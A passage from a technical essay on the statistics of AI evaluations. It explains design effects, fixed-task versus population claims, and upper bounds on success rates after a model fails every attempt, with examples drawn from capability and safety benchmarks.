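Choosing the tasks more carefully can raise the ceiling on the effective number of attempts. Survey designers often divide a population into strata, such as regions, and draw a set number of villages from each. Kalton and colleagues show that the average correlation within strata then largely replaces the overall correlation in the formula. In the earlier example, a model succeeds with probability 0.2 on half of the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, so ρ is 0.36. If the evaluator draws tasks from the whole mixture and makes ten attempts at each, the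 design effect is 4.24. Drawing half of the tasks from each group removes the between-task variance and lowers the design effect to 0.64, compared with 1 for independent trials on randomly drawn tasks. Real difficulty ratings won't sort tasks this neatly, and the evaluator also has to know what share of the population each stratum makes up.

### Spending a budget on tasks or on attempts

The most precise way to use n attempts is to make one attempt at each of n tasks. At ρ = 0.3, a thousand attempts spread evenly over 200 tasks are worth 455 independent ones, compared with 64 if they are spread over 20 tasks. But someone has to write each new task, build its environment, and check that the scoring works, while another attempt at an existing task may need only computing time.

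Let c₁ be the cost of adding a task and c₂ the cost of one attempt. J tasks with m attempts each then cost

C = J(c₁ + c₂m).

A budget of C therefore pays for J = C/(c₁ + c₂m) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

Var(p̂) = μ(1 − μ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m](c₁ + c₂m) / C.

Only the product of the two brackets depends on m. Multiplied out, it contains two terms that change with m: ρc₂m, which grows, and (1 − ρ)c₁/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, and solving for m gives the best number of attempts per task:

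m* = √[(c₁/c₂)(1 − ρ)/ρ].

The budget doesn't appear in the result. A larger budget should pay for more tasks, with the same number of attempts at each.

Suppose a new task costs as much as 100 attempts and ρ is 0.3. Then m* = √(100 × 0.7/0.3), or about 15. At these prices, the example evaluation cost the equivalent of 3,000 attempts, including 2,000 for its 20 tasks. The same budget could have paid for any of the following designs.

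| Attempts per task | Tasks | Total attempts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 | 64 |
| 15 | 26 | 390 | 75 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 33 |

The best design uses 390 attempts instead of 1,000 and is still about 18% more informative. The table shows that the exact number of attempts per task matters little near the optimum. Either 10 or 25 would give an effective sample size of about 73, so an evaluator with only a rough idea of ρ and the costs can still choose a good design.

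The rule comes from survey sampling and dates back at least to a 1953 textbook by Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and William Madow, which Valliant, Dever and Kreuter cite in *clusOpt2*, their software for the calculation. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, used it to decide how many women to interview in each area. Adding an area meant listing its households and travelling there, which cost as much as 10 interviews in Cambodia and 52 in Togo. The average ICC across 48 surveys was 0.06, and for typical costs the best number was about 20 women per area. For a cost ratio of 50 and an ICC of 0.30, closer to the values for AI tasks, their table gives 11 women per area.

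Kalton and colleagues warn that the cost model is too simple to apply uncritically, since in practice the cost ratio can differ between urban and rural areas. The cost of an attempt can vary far more between tasks in an AI evaluation. A simulated network attack that takes a model many hours costs much more to attempt than a short question, so the two kinds of task need separate calculations.

Bay and Yearick recommend a simpler rule, stopping at about 1/ρ attempts per problem and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. At ρ = 0.3, that means three or four attempts. Their rule ignores the cost of a new problem. It agrees with the cost-based rule when a new problem costs as much as 1/[ρ(1 − ρ)] attempts, or about five at ρ = 0.3. That cost might be realistic for questions drawn from a large existing collection. When experts have to build and test each task by hand, stopping at 1/ρ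 attempts could waste much of the money spent on building the tasks.

### An effective sample size for the mean only

A design effect applies only to the estimate and design it was calculated for. Kish and colleagues calculated more than a thousand sampling errors for each of several fertility surveys, and found that analysts had often carried design effects from one survey to another too readily. They recommended carrying over ρ instead and recalculating the design effect for the new group size. For example, if a benchmark has a design effect of 15.7 at 50 attempts per task, then ρ = 14.7/49 = 0.3, and an evaluator should use a design effect of 2.2 for a run with five attempts per task. That ρ may still be wrong for a different model or pass mark.

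The formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ applies to the mean success rate. Other statistics from the same attempts have their own design effects. Kalton and colleagues report that when two groups come from the same sampled areas, the design effect for the difference between their means is usually smaller than for the separate means. Comparing two AI models on the same tasks is a similar case. A hard set of tasks lowers both models' scores, and much of this shared error disappears when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other.

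Comparing two models on the same tasks can greatly reduce the design effect. Suppose the models have the same mean success rate and the same ρ, and their success probabilities have correlation r across tasks. The design effect for the difference between their scores is then 1 − ρ + mρ(1 − r). With ρ = 0.3, m = 50 and r = 0.9, it is 2.2, compared with 15.7 for each model's own score. Twenty tasks may therefore be enough to show that one model is better than another, even though each model's success rate remains very uncertain. If different tasks are hard for each model, r is lower and the reduction is smaller.

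Bay and Yearick restrict their exact results to the success fraction for similar reasons. The chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds depends on the whole distribution of success probabilities, and an answer chosen by majority vote depends on which wrong answers the model tends to repeat. An effective sample size of 64 therefore doesn't mean that 64 independent attempts could replace the original thousand attempts for every purpose. The later attempts may still be needed to find a rare success on a particular task.

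An upper bound after zero successes also needs more than the design effect. When all thousand attempts fail, p̂ is zero and so is the usual estimate of its variance, p̂(1 − p̂)/n, so multiplying that estimate by 15.7 doesn't widen the interval. The upper bound depends on how likely a thousand failures would be at each possible value of μ, and that probability can differ between populations with the same μ and ρ.

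## Claims about these tasks and claims about tasks like them

Evaluators can use the same attempts to support two different claims. A fixed-task claim is about the model's success on exactly the tasks they ran. A population claim is about its success on a wider set of tasks from which those tasks were sampled. The design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ applies to population claims. For fixed-task claims, the correlation instead makes the observed success rate more precise than a binomial calculation implies.

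### Two averages and two margins of error

Let p̄ be the average success probability of the J tasks in the evaluation. A fixed-task claim is about p̄, and a population claim is about μ, the average over the whole population of tasks. The observed success rate p̂ estimates both, but its likely error differs for each.

With the tasks held fixed, the variance of p̂ is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n. The average of p_i² over the J tasks is p̄² + s², where s² is the variance of the success probabilities within the list, so

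Var(p̂, tasks fixed) = [p̄(1 − p̄) − s²] / n.

A binomial calculation that ignores differences between tasks gives a variance of p̄(1 − p̄)/n. The fixed-task variance divided by this binomial variance is 1 − s²/[p̄(1 − p̄)]. The fraction is the intraclass correlation, ρ, that the J tasks would have if they were the entire population, so the design effect for a fixed-task claim is 1 − ρ.

The factor is below 1 because every task gets the same number of attempts. If each of a thousand trials used a task picked at random from the twenty, the number of attempts at easy tasks would vary from one evaluation to the next. Making fifty attempts at every task removes that variation. At ρ = 0.3, a thousand attempts give the same precision as about 1,429 independent trials for a fixed-task claim, and 64 for a population claim.

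GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each and fully solved the task in 218 of the 250 runs, or 87.2%. Treating the runs as independent trials gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. That is nearly four times too large for a claim about these 50 tasks, for which the standard error is about 0.6 points because only two tasks had mixed results. It is less than half the standard error of 4.6 points for a claim about a population from which the 50 tasks were a random sample.

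The limit on how much repeated attempts can reduce uncertainty applies only to claims about the wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can make the uncertainty about a benchmark's own average as small as the evaluator likes.

### Why the naive bound holds for the tasks that were run

When every attempt fails, the variance formulas give no upper bound. But the naive binomial bound, 0.30% in the example evaluation, is a valid 95% bound on p̄ no matter how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

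Attempts are independent once the tasks are fixed, so the probability that all of them fail is

P(all fail) = [(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_J)]^m.

The geometric mean of the J failure probabilities is the J-th root of their product. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, which here is 1 − p̄. The product is therefore at most (1 − p̄)^J, and

P(all fail) ≤ (1 − p̄)^(Jm) = (1 − p̄)^n.

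The naive bound U satisfies (1 − U)^n = 0.05. If p̄ were higher than U, the probability of n failures would be below 5%, as a 95% upper bound requires.

The two sides are equal only if all the tasks are equally hard. Differences in difficulty make the bound too high, but only slightly in this example. In the most unequal case, the model can succeed on only one of the twenty tasks. Fifty failures on that task limit its success probability to 5.8%, which limits the average over all twenty to 0.291%, compared with 0.299% if the tasks are equally hard. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know ρ to make a claim about these fixed tasks after a thousand failures.

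The proof does not bound μ, the population mean. In the earlier example, the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, so a sample of twenty tasks may contain none that it can solve. The bound of 0.30% is then correct for those twenty tasks, where p̄ is zero, even though μ is 10%.

### The case for fixed tasks

A benchmark is a chosen list of tasks, and many questions about it concern only that list. For example, a developer may want to know whether a new version of an agent does better on it than the old one. Both versions attempt the same tasks, so chance in choosing the tasks adds no error to a comparison of the two on that list.

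Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning to calculate the confidence intervals in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. They studied how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent, for instance by retraining the model or having it rewrite its own prompt after each failure. They tested the agent on 36 puzzles from InterCode CTF, a collection based on a security competition for high school students. Eight hours of computing on one high-end processor, costing less than $36, improved the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline.

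The intervals come from resampling the 12 runs at each of the 36 puzzles 5,000 times, with the puzzles held fixed. The stated reason was that the mix of task difficulty was constant across the experiments, so only the runs contributed relevant variation. That is right for a comparison on those 36 puzzles. Resampling the puzzles too would widen the intervals to account for puzzles outside the comparison.

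The argument is weaker for the claim that a method improves hacking agents in general. Rewriting the prompt might help a great deal on puzzles where the agent repeats the same useless command and not at all on others. A different set of 36 puzzles could then show a much larger or smaller gain, even though both versions of the agent attempt the same puzzles.

### The case for a population

Safety evaluations rarely concern the test tasks themselves. Finding the hidden answer to a practice puzzle does no damage, but someone could use the same model against real systems, which the attacker chooses and the evaluator hasn't seen. A claim about that risk has to cover tasks outside the test.

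Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, bases his whole analysis on this wider aim. He treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population", so the score estimates an underlying skill. The software library *evalci* (2026) also treats a benchmark score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. Its reanalysis of a public comparison found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

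On this view, even a comparison of two models on the same questions must account for uncertainty from task sampling, unless one model's advantage is the same on every question.

Lowering the temperature can make an estimate of the model's score on these questions more precise while making an estimate for the population of similar questions less precise. In Miller's example, a model answers true/false questions, and its chances of being correct are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. Repeated answers no longer vary, which removes all uncertainty about the model's score on those questions at that setting. But the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, so an evaluator who could have averaged many answers per question at the original temperature gets a less precise estimate for the population.

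A high score on a fixed list of tasks can also be accurate but weak evidence of general skill. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a script that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, their own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. The script is as good as the model at the OSWorld tasks, but it has no general ability to use a computer.

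D'Oro and colleagues also measured how often fixed-task intervals contain the true score when they are used for a wider claim. In simulations based on DigiWorld results, nominal 95% intervals built by resampling only the runs contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the starting conditions as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios (templates such as "send an amount to a recipient") raised it to 95%. They did not resample the benchmark's 15 apps because they regard the apps as a curated set. Their intervals therefore support a claim about new scenarios in these apps, but not about new apps.

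### An older dispute about words

Psychologists have argued over the same question since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, participants respond to words from two categories, and the researcher compares the average response times for each category. Many researchers treated the participants as a sample of people but the words as if no others existed. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", developing a point that Coleman had raised in 1964.

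Suppose the words chosen for one category happen to be slightly easier. Testing more participants will make the difference in response times more certain, but that difference is between two lists of words and may not hold between the categories. Participants correspond to attempts in an AI evaluation, and words correspond to tasks. Adding participants or attempts narrows the interval around the average for the chosen words or tasks, which may differ from the average the researcher wants.

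Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that many language materials have to be treated as samples, because people can combine a finite vocabulary into far more sentences than any study could include. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes a similar case for tests of reasoning, where researchers usually want to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations showing that statistical tests that allow for only one of the two kinds of sampling can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended. At the usual 5% level, that would mean finding an effect at least half the time when none exists.

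*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* notes that most researchers would question a brain-imaging study that compared five people with five others, yet many compare equally small sets of stimuli. Evaluators should be as cautious about results from twenty tasks as they would be about a survey of twenty people.

Clark's critics disputed that ignoring the sampling of words is always a mistake. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) cites work by Raaijmakers for the view that ignoring it may be justified if the experimenter has controlled the differences between words, for example by matching the two lists closely or showing the same words under both conditions. The AI counterpart is running two models on the same tasks, which usually still leaves some uncertainty about other tasks. Thirty years after Clark's paper, *A further look at the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*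 (2003) still found considerable confusion about how to analyse such experiments.

### When nobody drew the tasks at random

A more basic objection to population claims is that most evaluators don't draw their tasks at random from a population. They write tasks they can score automatically, or take them from competitions or their own work. The usual formulas depend on a random draw, which gives every task in the population a known chance of selection. Milletarì and Kundu acknowledge that treating tasks as independent draws from a population is a modelling assumption. They warn that deliberately chosen tasks may need a different model and that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

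The problem is bias as well as variance. Suppose a model succeeds at 2% of the attacks that are easy to score automatically and 10% of the others, and each kind makes up half the population. An evaluator who tests only the first kind is estimating 2% when the population mean is 6%. More tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be centred on 2%.

Selection can also make the usual population formula overstate the uncertainty. A careful author who includes the right proportions of easy and hard tasks may get closer to the population mean than a random draw would. Without knowing how the author chose the tasks, one can't tell whether 1 + (m − 1)ρ is too large or too small.

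In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) used 15 tasks from a transport-data project they had taken part in, and did not estimate how often similar tasks arise elsewhere. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the tasks, but said that the intervals describe only this set of tasks.

One model with four billion parameters succeeded in 77.3% of its 75 attempts, and the published interval, calculated by resampling tasks, ran from 57.3% to 93.3%. The model solved ten of the 15 tasks in all five attempts, so any variation between attempts came from the other five. The margin of error for these 15 tasks is therefore at most about 7 points either way, whereas the published interval extends 20 points below the score and 16 above it. That interval is far too wide to describe the model's success on these tasks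 alone. It better describes how much the score depends on which tasks were included.

No formula can guarantee a claim about a population of tasks without random sampling, so the objection about hand-picked tasks is correct on that point. But a narrow fixed-task interval doesn't help if readers generalise from it anyway. The population interval at least estimates how much the score would vary if someone had drawn the same number of tasks at random from a population as varied as this set. That is a reasonable starting point for a wider claim, though the evaluator still has to argue separately that the selection of tasks didn't distort the result.

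A stricter default would be to assume that a result holds only in conditions very like those of the study, as the psychologist Tal Yarkoni describes in a passage quoted by *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*. The post argues that even this can be too generous, since a result may not hold even in the study's own conditions. The equivalent problem in an AI evaluation is a score based on too few attempts to be reliable even for the tasks in the list.

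### Sampling from a finite list

Sometimes the population of tasks is real and finite. For example, an evaluator may run a random subset of a large benchmark to save money, but want to estimate the model's average success on the full benchmark. The uncertainty then falls between that of the fixed-task claim and that of the claim about an unlimited population.

Suppose that the list contains N tasks and the evaluator draws J of them without replacement. Let σ² be the variance of the p_i over the whole list. Because the deviations of all N success probabilities from their mean add up to zero, drawing an easier task leaves slightly harder ones behind. Two different tasks in the sample therefore have a covariance of −σ²/(N − 1). Adding up the variances and covariances gives the variance of the average success probability in the sample:

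Var(p̄) = (σ²/J) × (N − J)/(N − 1).

The last factor is the finite population correction. It is zero if the evaluator runs every task in the list and approaches 1 if the list is much longer than the sample. It applies only to the variation between tasks. Attempts at a task are a sample from an unlimited supply, so the variance from chance within tasks remains (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ and ρ now refer to the list. The sum of the two parts gives a design effect of

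DEFF = 1 − ρ + mρ(N − J)/(N − 1).

If J = N, this is the fixed-task factor, 1 − ρ. As N grows without limit, it approaches 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The table uses 20 tasks, 50 attempts per task, and ρ = 0.3.

| Tasks in the full list | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.7 | 1,429 |
| 25 | 3.8 | 261 |
| 40 | 8.4 | 119 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 78 |
| 200 | 14.3 | 70 |
| No limit | 15.7 | 64 |

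Leaving out only five of 25 tasks makes the estimate far less precise. At this correlation, most of the uncertainty then comes from the five tasks the model never attempted.

Wei and colleagues' 36 puzzles can also be seen as a sample of this kind. The researchers started with 100 tasks, removed ten that were broken or that the agent could not attempt, and divided the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing. For a simple random draw of 36 from 90, the correction would be 54/89, or about 0.61, so the variance between tasks would be 39% lower than for an unlimited population. They also balanced the split by difficulty, measured by the agent's success rate in ten earlier runs, and this balancing should reduce the variance further. With this correction, they could extend a claim about the 36 puzzles to all 90, though not to hacking in general.

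After zero successes, the evaluator has to calculate the upper bound directly from the probability of that result. Suppose that a model can either always or never solve each task in a list of 40, and that it fails all 20 tasks in a random sample. If four tasks in the list were solvable, the sample would have a 5.3% chance of missing them all. With five, the chance would be 2.4%. The 95% upper bound is therefore four tasks in 40, or 10%, compared with 13.9% for an unlimited population. If the list contained only 25 tasks, the bound would be one in 25, or 4%.

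### Which claim a sentence makes

Reports often omit which tasks a number refers to. One way to find out is to imagine that every task was replaced with a new one made in the same way, and that the model did much better on the new tasks. If the original sentence would still be true, it is a fixed-task claim. If the new result would count against it, it is a population claim. When the replacements could only come from the rest of a definite list, the population is finite and the finite population correction applies.

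| Sentence in a report | If the model solved several replacement tasks | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| "On these 20 tasks, the model's average success rate is below 0.30%." | Still true | Fixed-task |
| "The model solves almost none of the 200 tasks in our suite, of which we ran 20." | In doubt, if the replacements came from the other 180 | Finite list |
| "The model cannot carry out attacks of this kind." | False | Population |

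A paper can make claims both about the tasks it tested and about tasks like them. Wei and colleagues report the gain of more than 40% on InterCode CTF, then write in their discussion that "cybersecurity capabilities can improve by 40%". Results on other puzzles could contradict the second claim but not the first. García-Carrasco and colleagues also go beyond their 15 tasks when they conclude that models small enough for one consumer graphics card can support "a meaningful share of data-engineering work". They add, however, that the findings describe the configurations they tested rather than data engineering as a whole.

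The sentence "the model's success rate is below 0.30%" leaves out which tasks it covers. Most readers would take it as a claim about the model's general ability, which a thousand failures on twenty tasks do not support. Adding "on these 20 tasks" makes it correct. To make the general claim, the evaluator has to replace 0.30% with an upper bound for the wider population of tasks, which can be as high as 13.9% when only twenty tasks were tested.

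## What zero successes prove when attempts cluster by task

If a model fails all of a thousand attempts spread over twenty tasks, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.30% for those tasks and higher for the population of tasks they came from. The size of the difference depends on how the model's success rate varies from task to task.

### Uneven tasks make a run of failures more likely

If a task has success probability p, all m attempts at it fail with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging this over the population gives the chance that a randomly drawn task produces no success. For J tasks drawn independently, the chance of no success anywhere is

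P(no success) = (E[(1 − p)^m])^J.

The chance that all m attempts at a task fail, (1 − p)^m, falls steeply as the success probability p rises from 0, then flattens out. With fifty attempts, raising p from 0 to 2% cuts this chance from 100% to 36%, but raising p from 2% to 4% only cuts it to 13%. If half the tasks are impossible for the model and the other half have a success probability of 4%, the average chance that all fifty attempts at a task fail is 56%, compared with 36% if every task had the mean probability of 2%.

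Jensen's inequality covers the general case. The average of a curve that bends this way is never below the curve's value at the average, so

E[(1 − p)^m] ≥ (1 − μ)^m.

With two or more attempts per task, the two sides are equal only if all tasks have the same success probability. Bay and Yearick use the inequality to show that repeated sampling solves fewer problems at least once than the independent-trials formula predicts. Moving the success probabilities further apart without changing their mean can only widen the gap.

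The naive binomial bound is the value of μ at which (1 − μ)^n equals 5%. If tasks differ in success rate, the chance that all n attempts fail at that μ is above 5%, so the bound is too low for a claim about the task population. The table shows how large this effect is for 20 tasks with 50 attempts each, in populations that each have a mean success rate of 1%.

| Population of tasks | Chance that 50 attempts at one task all fail | Chance of 1,000 failures |
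|---|---|---|
| Every task at 1% | 60.5% | 0.004% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2% | 63.1% | 0.01% |
| One task in 10 at 10%, the rest at zero | 90.1% | 12% |
| One task in 50 at 50%, the rest at zero | 98.0% | 67% |
| One task in 100 always solved, the rest never | 99.0% | 82% |

A thousand failures practically rule out a mean of 1% in the first two populations. In the last three they are no great surprise.

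### Four upper bounds from the same thousand failures

Consider a model that fails all fifty attempts at each of twenty tasks. The probability of this result is at least 5% only if the chance of no success on a single task is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 0.861. With 95% confidence, then, fifty attempts would produce a success on at most 13.9% of the tasks in the population, however the tasks differ. Bounding the mean success rate also requires some idea of how often the model succeeds at the tasks it can solve.

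**No assumption about ρ.** The model might always succeed at the tasks it can solve. Because (1 − p)^m is never more than 1 − p, the average chance of total failure is at most 1 − μ, and it reaches that value when every task is either always or never solved. The bound is then

1 − 0.05^(1/J) = 13.9%.

The number of attempts m doesn't appear in it. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the correlation learns no more about μ from fifty failures per task than from one.

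Suppose the evaluator has reason to believe that ρ is 0.3. By the retry formula, the chance of succeeding again after a success is c = μ + ρ(1 − μ). In the worst case, meaning the population with this μ and ρ that is most likely to produce a thousand failures, a share μ/c of the tasks have success probability c and the rest are impossible.

To prove this for three or more attempts per task, draw the parabola that meets the curve (1 − p)^m at p = 0 and touches it at p = c. The curve minus the parabola equals p(p − c)² times one sixth of the curve's third derivative at some point between 0 and 1. That derivative is never positive, so the curve never rises above the parabola. The average height of a parabola depends only on the averages of p and p², which μ and ρ determine. No population with this μ and ρ can therefore have a higher chance of total failure than the parabola's average. The two-value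 population reaches it, because the curve and the parabola coincide at 0 and c. The largest possible value is

E[(1 − p)^m] = 1 − (μ/c)[1 − (1 − c)^m].

At ρ = 0.3, fifty attempts at a solvable task almost never all fail, so twenty tasks will produce zero successes almost only when none of them is solvable. If 13.9% of tasks are solvable, the chance of drawing twenty that are not is 0.861^20, or 5%. The bound is therefore the mean success rate μ at which μ/c, the share of solvable tasks, equals 0.139. That mean is 4.6%, and the corresponding success rate on solvable tasks, c, is 33.2%.

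The binomial formula can account for clustering if the effective sample size replaces the number of attempts. The design effect is 15.7, which gives an effective sample size of 63.7. With zero successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/63.7), which is also 4.6%.

The two results agree because both give each task the weight of about 1/ρ independent trials. There is also a more general reason why the effective sample size works here. Let K be the number of successes at one task. The square of its mean can't exceed P(K > 0) × E[K²], and writing this out gives

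P(K > 0) ≥ mμ / [1 + (m − 1)c].

When μ is small, c is close to ρ, and the right-hand side is μ times the effective number of attempts at the task. So in any population with a small mean, a task is at least about as likely to produce a success as the effective sample size implies. This makes the bound cautious when the evaluation has many tasks. With only twenty tasks, the bound isn't very small and can fall slightly below the worst case.

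**The beta-binomial model.** If success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the chance that all m attempts at a task fail is the product

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)].

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt at a task fails, given that all earlier ones did. At ρ = 0.3, a + b is 2.33, so a mean of 1.92% makes a equal to 0.045. The fifty factors then multiply to 0.861, as required. The bound is therefore 1.9%, less than half the bound from the effective sample size.

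| Upper bound on μ | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.60% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Effective sample size | 1.03% | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| Worst case for this ρ | 0.85% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| No assumption about ρ | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

At ρ = 0.05, the bound from the effective sample size is higher than the worst-case bound, so it is more cautious than necessary for any population with that correlation. All three bounds that use ρ increase with it, so an evaluator who can only put an upper limit on ρ can use that limit in place of ρ. Justifying the limit after a thousand failures is a separate problem.

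Some evaluators may find it easier to put an upper limit on the easiest task's success probability than to choose a correlation. If no task in the population has a success probability above p_max, the worst case is again a mixture of impossible tasks and tasks at p_max, and p_max replaces c in the formula. With p_max = 10%, the thousand failures give a bound of 1.4%.

### Why the beta model gives a lower bound

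The worst-case bound and the beta-binomial bound use the same μ and ρ. They differ because further attempts keep revealing new solvable tasks in the beta-binomial population but stop doing so in the worst-case population.

In the worst-case population, the solvable tasks have a success probability of about one third. A few attempts at each task are enough to identify nearly all of them, so the rest of the fifty add little information. Each task counts for at most about 1/ρ independent trials, however many attempts the model makes.

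A beta distribution makes no task strictly impossible. After j failures at a task, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is a/(a + b + j), which shrinks but never reaches zero. Added up over the attempts, these chances grow with the logarithm of m. For a small μ, each task counts for roughly

(a + b)[1/(a + b) + 1/(a + b + 1) + … + 1/(a + b + m − 1)]

independent trials. At ρ = 0.3 the sum is 7.8 after fifty attempts and 13.1 after five hundred, whereas the correlation ceiling for estimating a mean is 3.3. Twenty tasks with fifty attempts each are then equivalent to about 155 trials, and the rule of three turns these into a bound of 1.9%.

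In the beta population with a mean of 1.92%, no task is strictly impossible, but the model's success probability is below one in a million on 57% of the tasks. It is between one in a thousand and one in a hundred on another 8%, and between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand on nearly as many. Each tenfold increase in attempts gives the model a realistic chance of success on another such band of tasks, so continued failure keeps providing new evidence. The next table shows the consequences at ρ = 0.3, again with twenty tasks.

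| Attempts per task | Naive binomial | Beta-binomial | Effective sample size | Worst case | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 0.30% | 1.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| 500 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 13.9% |

The bound therefore depends on both the intraclass correlation ρ and how many tasks have a small or zero probability of success. If some tasks are impossible and the rest all have the same success probability, the bound is 2.1% at ρ = 0.13, which is higher than the beta model's bound at ρ = 0.3.

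Evidence from mathematics problems favours the beta model. In the logs that Bay and Yearick analysed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at a set of competition problems, with a correlation of 0.48. A beta distribution with these values predicts that 5.5% of the problems would remain unsolved after 10,000 attempts each. Only about 2% did, so there was no large group of impossible problems.

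That result may not hold for dangerous capabilities. The answer to a competition problem is often a short expression, which a model can reach by a lucky guess, but a long attack on a computer network may need a step that the model never takes. Bay and Yearick allow for this by adding to the distribution a group of tasks with zero probability of success. The share of tasks solved at least once then levels off below 100%, however many attempts the model makes. We can't tell from a thousand failures how large that group is.

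### The dispute over the effective sample size

Kaur applies the design effect to prompts instead of repeated attempts. Safety benchmarks often contain many prompts written from a modest number of templates and paraphrases. Responses to prompts in the same family tend to agree, so a family can be treated as a task and its prompts as attempts. With 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. At that design effect, the 520 prompts in AdvBench would have an effective sample size of 153.

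The loss is considerable on Kaur's own measure of evidence, a likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the probability of seeing no harmful outputs under two possible harm rates, one half the other. For rates of 0.5% and 1%, 520 independent prompts without a harmful answer multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly 14. With 153 prompts, the factor is about 2.2.

Kaur nevertheless regards a binomial calculation with the effective sample size as only a first approximation, because the design effect describes a variance rather than the probability of a particular result. Her template for reporting a test with no harmful outputs asks for two upper bounds. The first is the Clopper-Pearson bound for the actual number of trials, and the second allows for clustering. The second bound can come from a beta-binomial model or from generalized estimating equations, which estimate the uncertainty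 of a mean from the variation between groups. She rules out a Clopper-Pearson interval based on the effective sample size because the interval applies to a whole number of independent trials.

Survey statisticians have used this interval since the 1990s. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed it for rare conditions such as HIV infection. In their limited simulations, it contained the true proportion more reliably than intervals based on the normal, logit or Poisson approximations. Gray, Haslett and Kuzmicich, in *Confidence Intervals for Proportions Estimated from Complex Sample Designs*, simulated surveys with a small number of large clusters and many people selected from each. A grid of twenty tasks with fifty attempts each has much the same structure.

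Ward (2019), in *kg nchs*, sets out the steps of the Korn-Graubard interval:

1. Estimate the proportion p̂ and its variance from the clustered sample, and divide p̂(1 − p̂) by that variance to get the effective sample size.
2. Multiply the effective sample size by the square of t(n − 1)/t(d), a ratio of two quantiles of Student's t distribution. The number d is usually the number of clusters minus the number of strata.
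3. Put the adjusted sample size, and the same size times p̂ as the number of successes, into the Clopper-Pearson formula.

The second step adjusts for how hard it is to estimate a variance from few clusters. With twenty tasks in a single stratum, d is 19. If the evaluator assumes ρ is 0.3, this step reduces the effective sample size from 63.7 to 57.7 and raises the bound from 4.6% to 5.1%.

The first step fails when there are no successes, because the effective sample size is then zero divided by zero. For official US health statistics, *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) requires the analyst to use the actual sample size instead, and an official to review the estimate before publication. The result is the naive binomial bound, which ignores clustering in the case where it matters most.

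In Ward's example from a national survey of visits to doctors, none of the 376 sampled visits by Hispanic men aged 18 to 44 involved congestive heart failure. His software reports a two-sided upper limit of 0.98%, which assumes the visits are independent. Visits by Hispanic women aged 65 and over did include some cases, and the effective sample size for their 440 visits was 119, a design effect of 3.7. If the men's visits had the same design effect, their upper limit would be 3.6%.

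An evaluator can't cite official practice in support of the 4.6% bound, which depends on a value of ρ from outside the data. Kaur's alternatives have the same limitation. When every task has zero successes, generalized estimating equations estimate no variation between tasks and cannot produce a meaningful upper bound. A beta-binomial model with a mean of zero fits a thousand failures perfectly whatever the correlation, so the evaluator has to supply ρ for this model too.

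The formula 1 − 0.05^(1/n) has a value for any positive n, so it matters little that an effective sample size is rarely a whole number. It is more useful to ask how often each bound would be too low. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the true mean success rate is just above the bound. The bound is then too low whenever all thousand attempts fail, which should happen at most 5% of the time.

| Method | Bound | Failure rate if success probabilities follow a beta distribution | Failure rate if tasks are impossible or equally solvable |
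|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 0.30% | 63% | 82% |
| Beta-binomial | 1.9% | 5% | 28% |
| Effective sample size | 4.6% | 0.07% | 5.1% |
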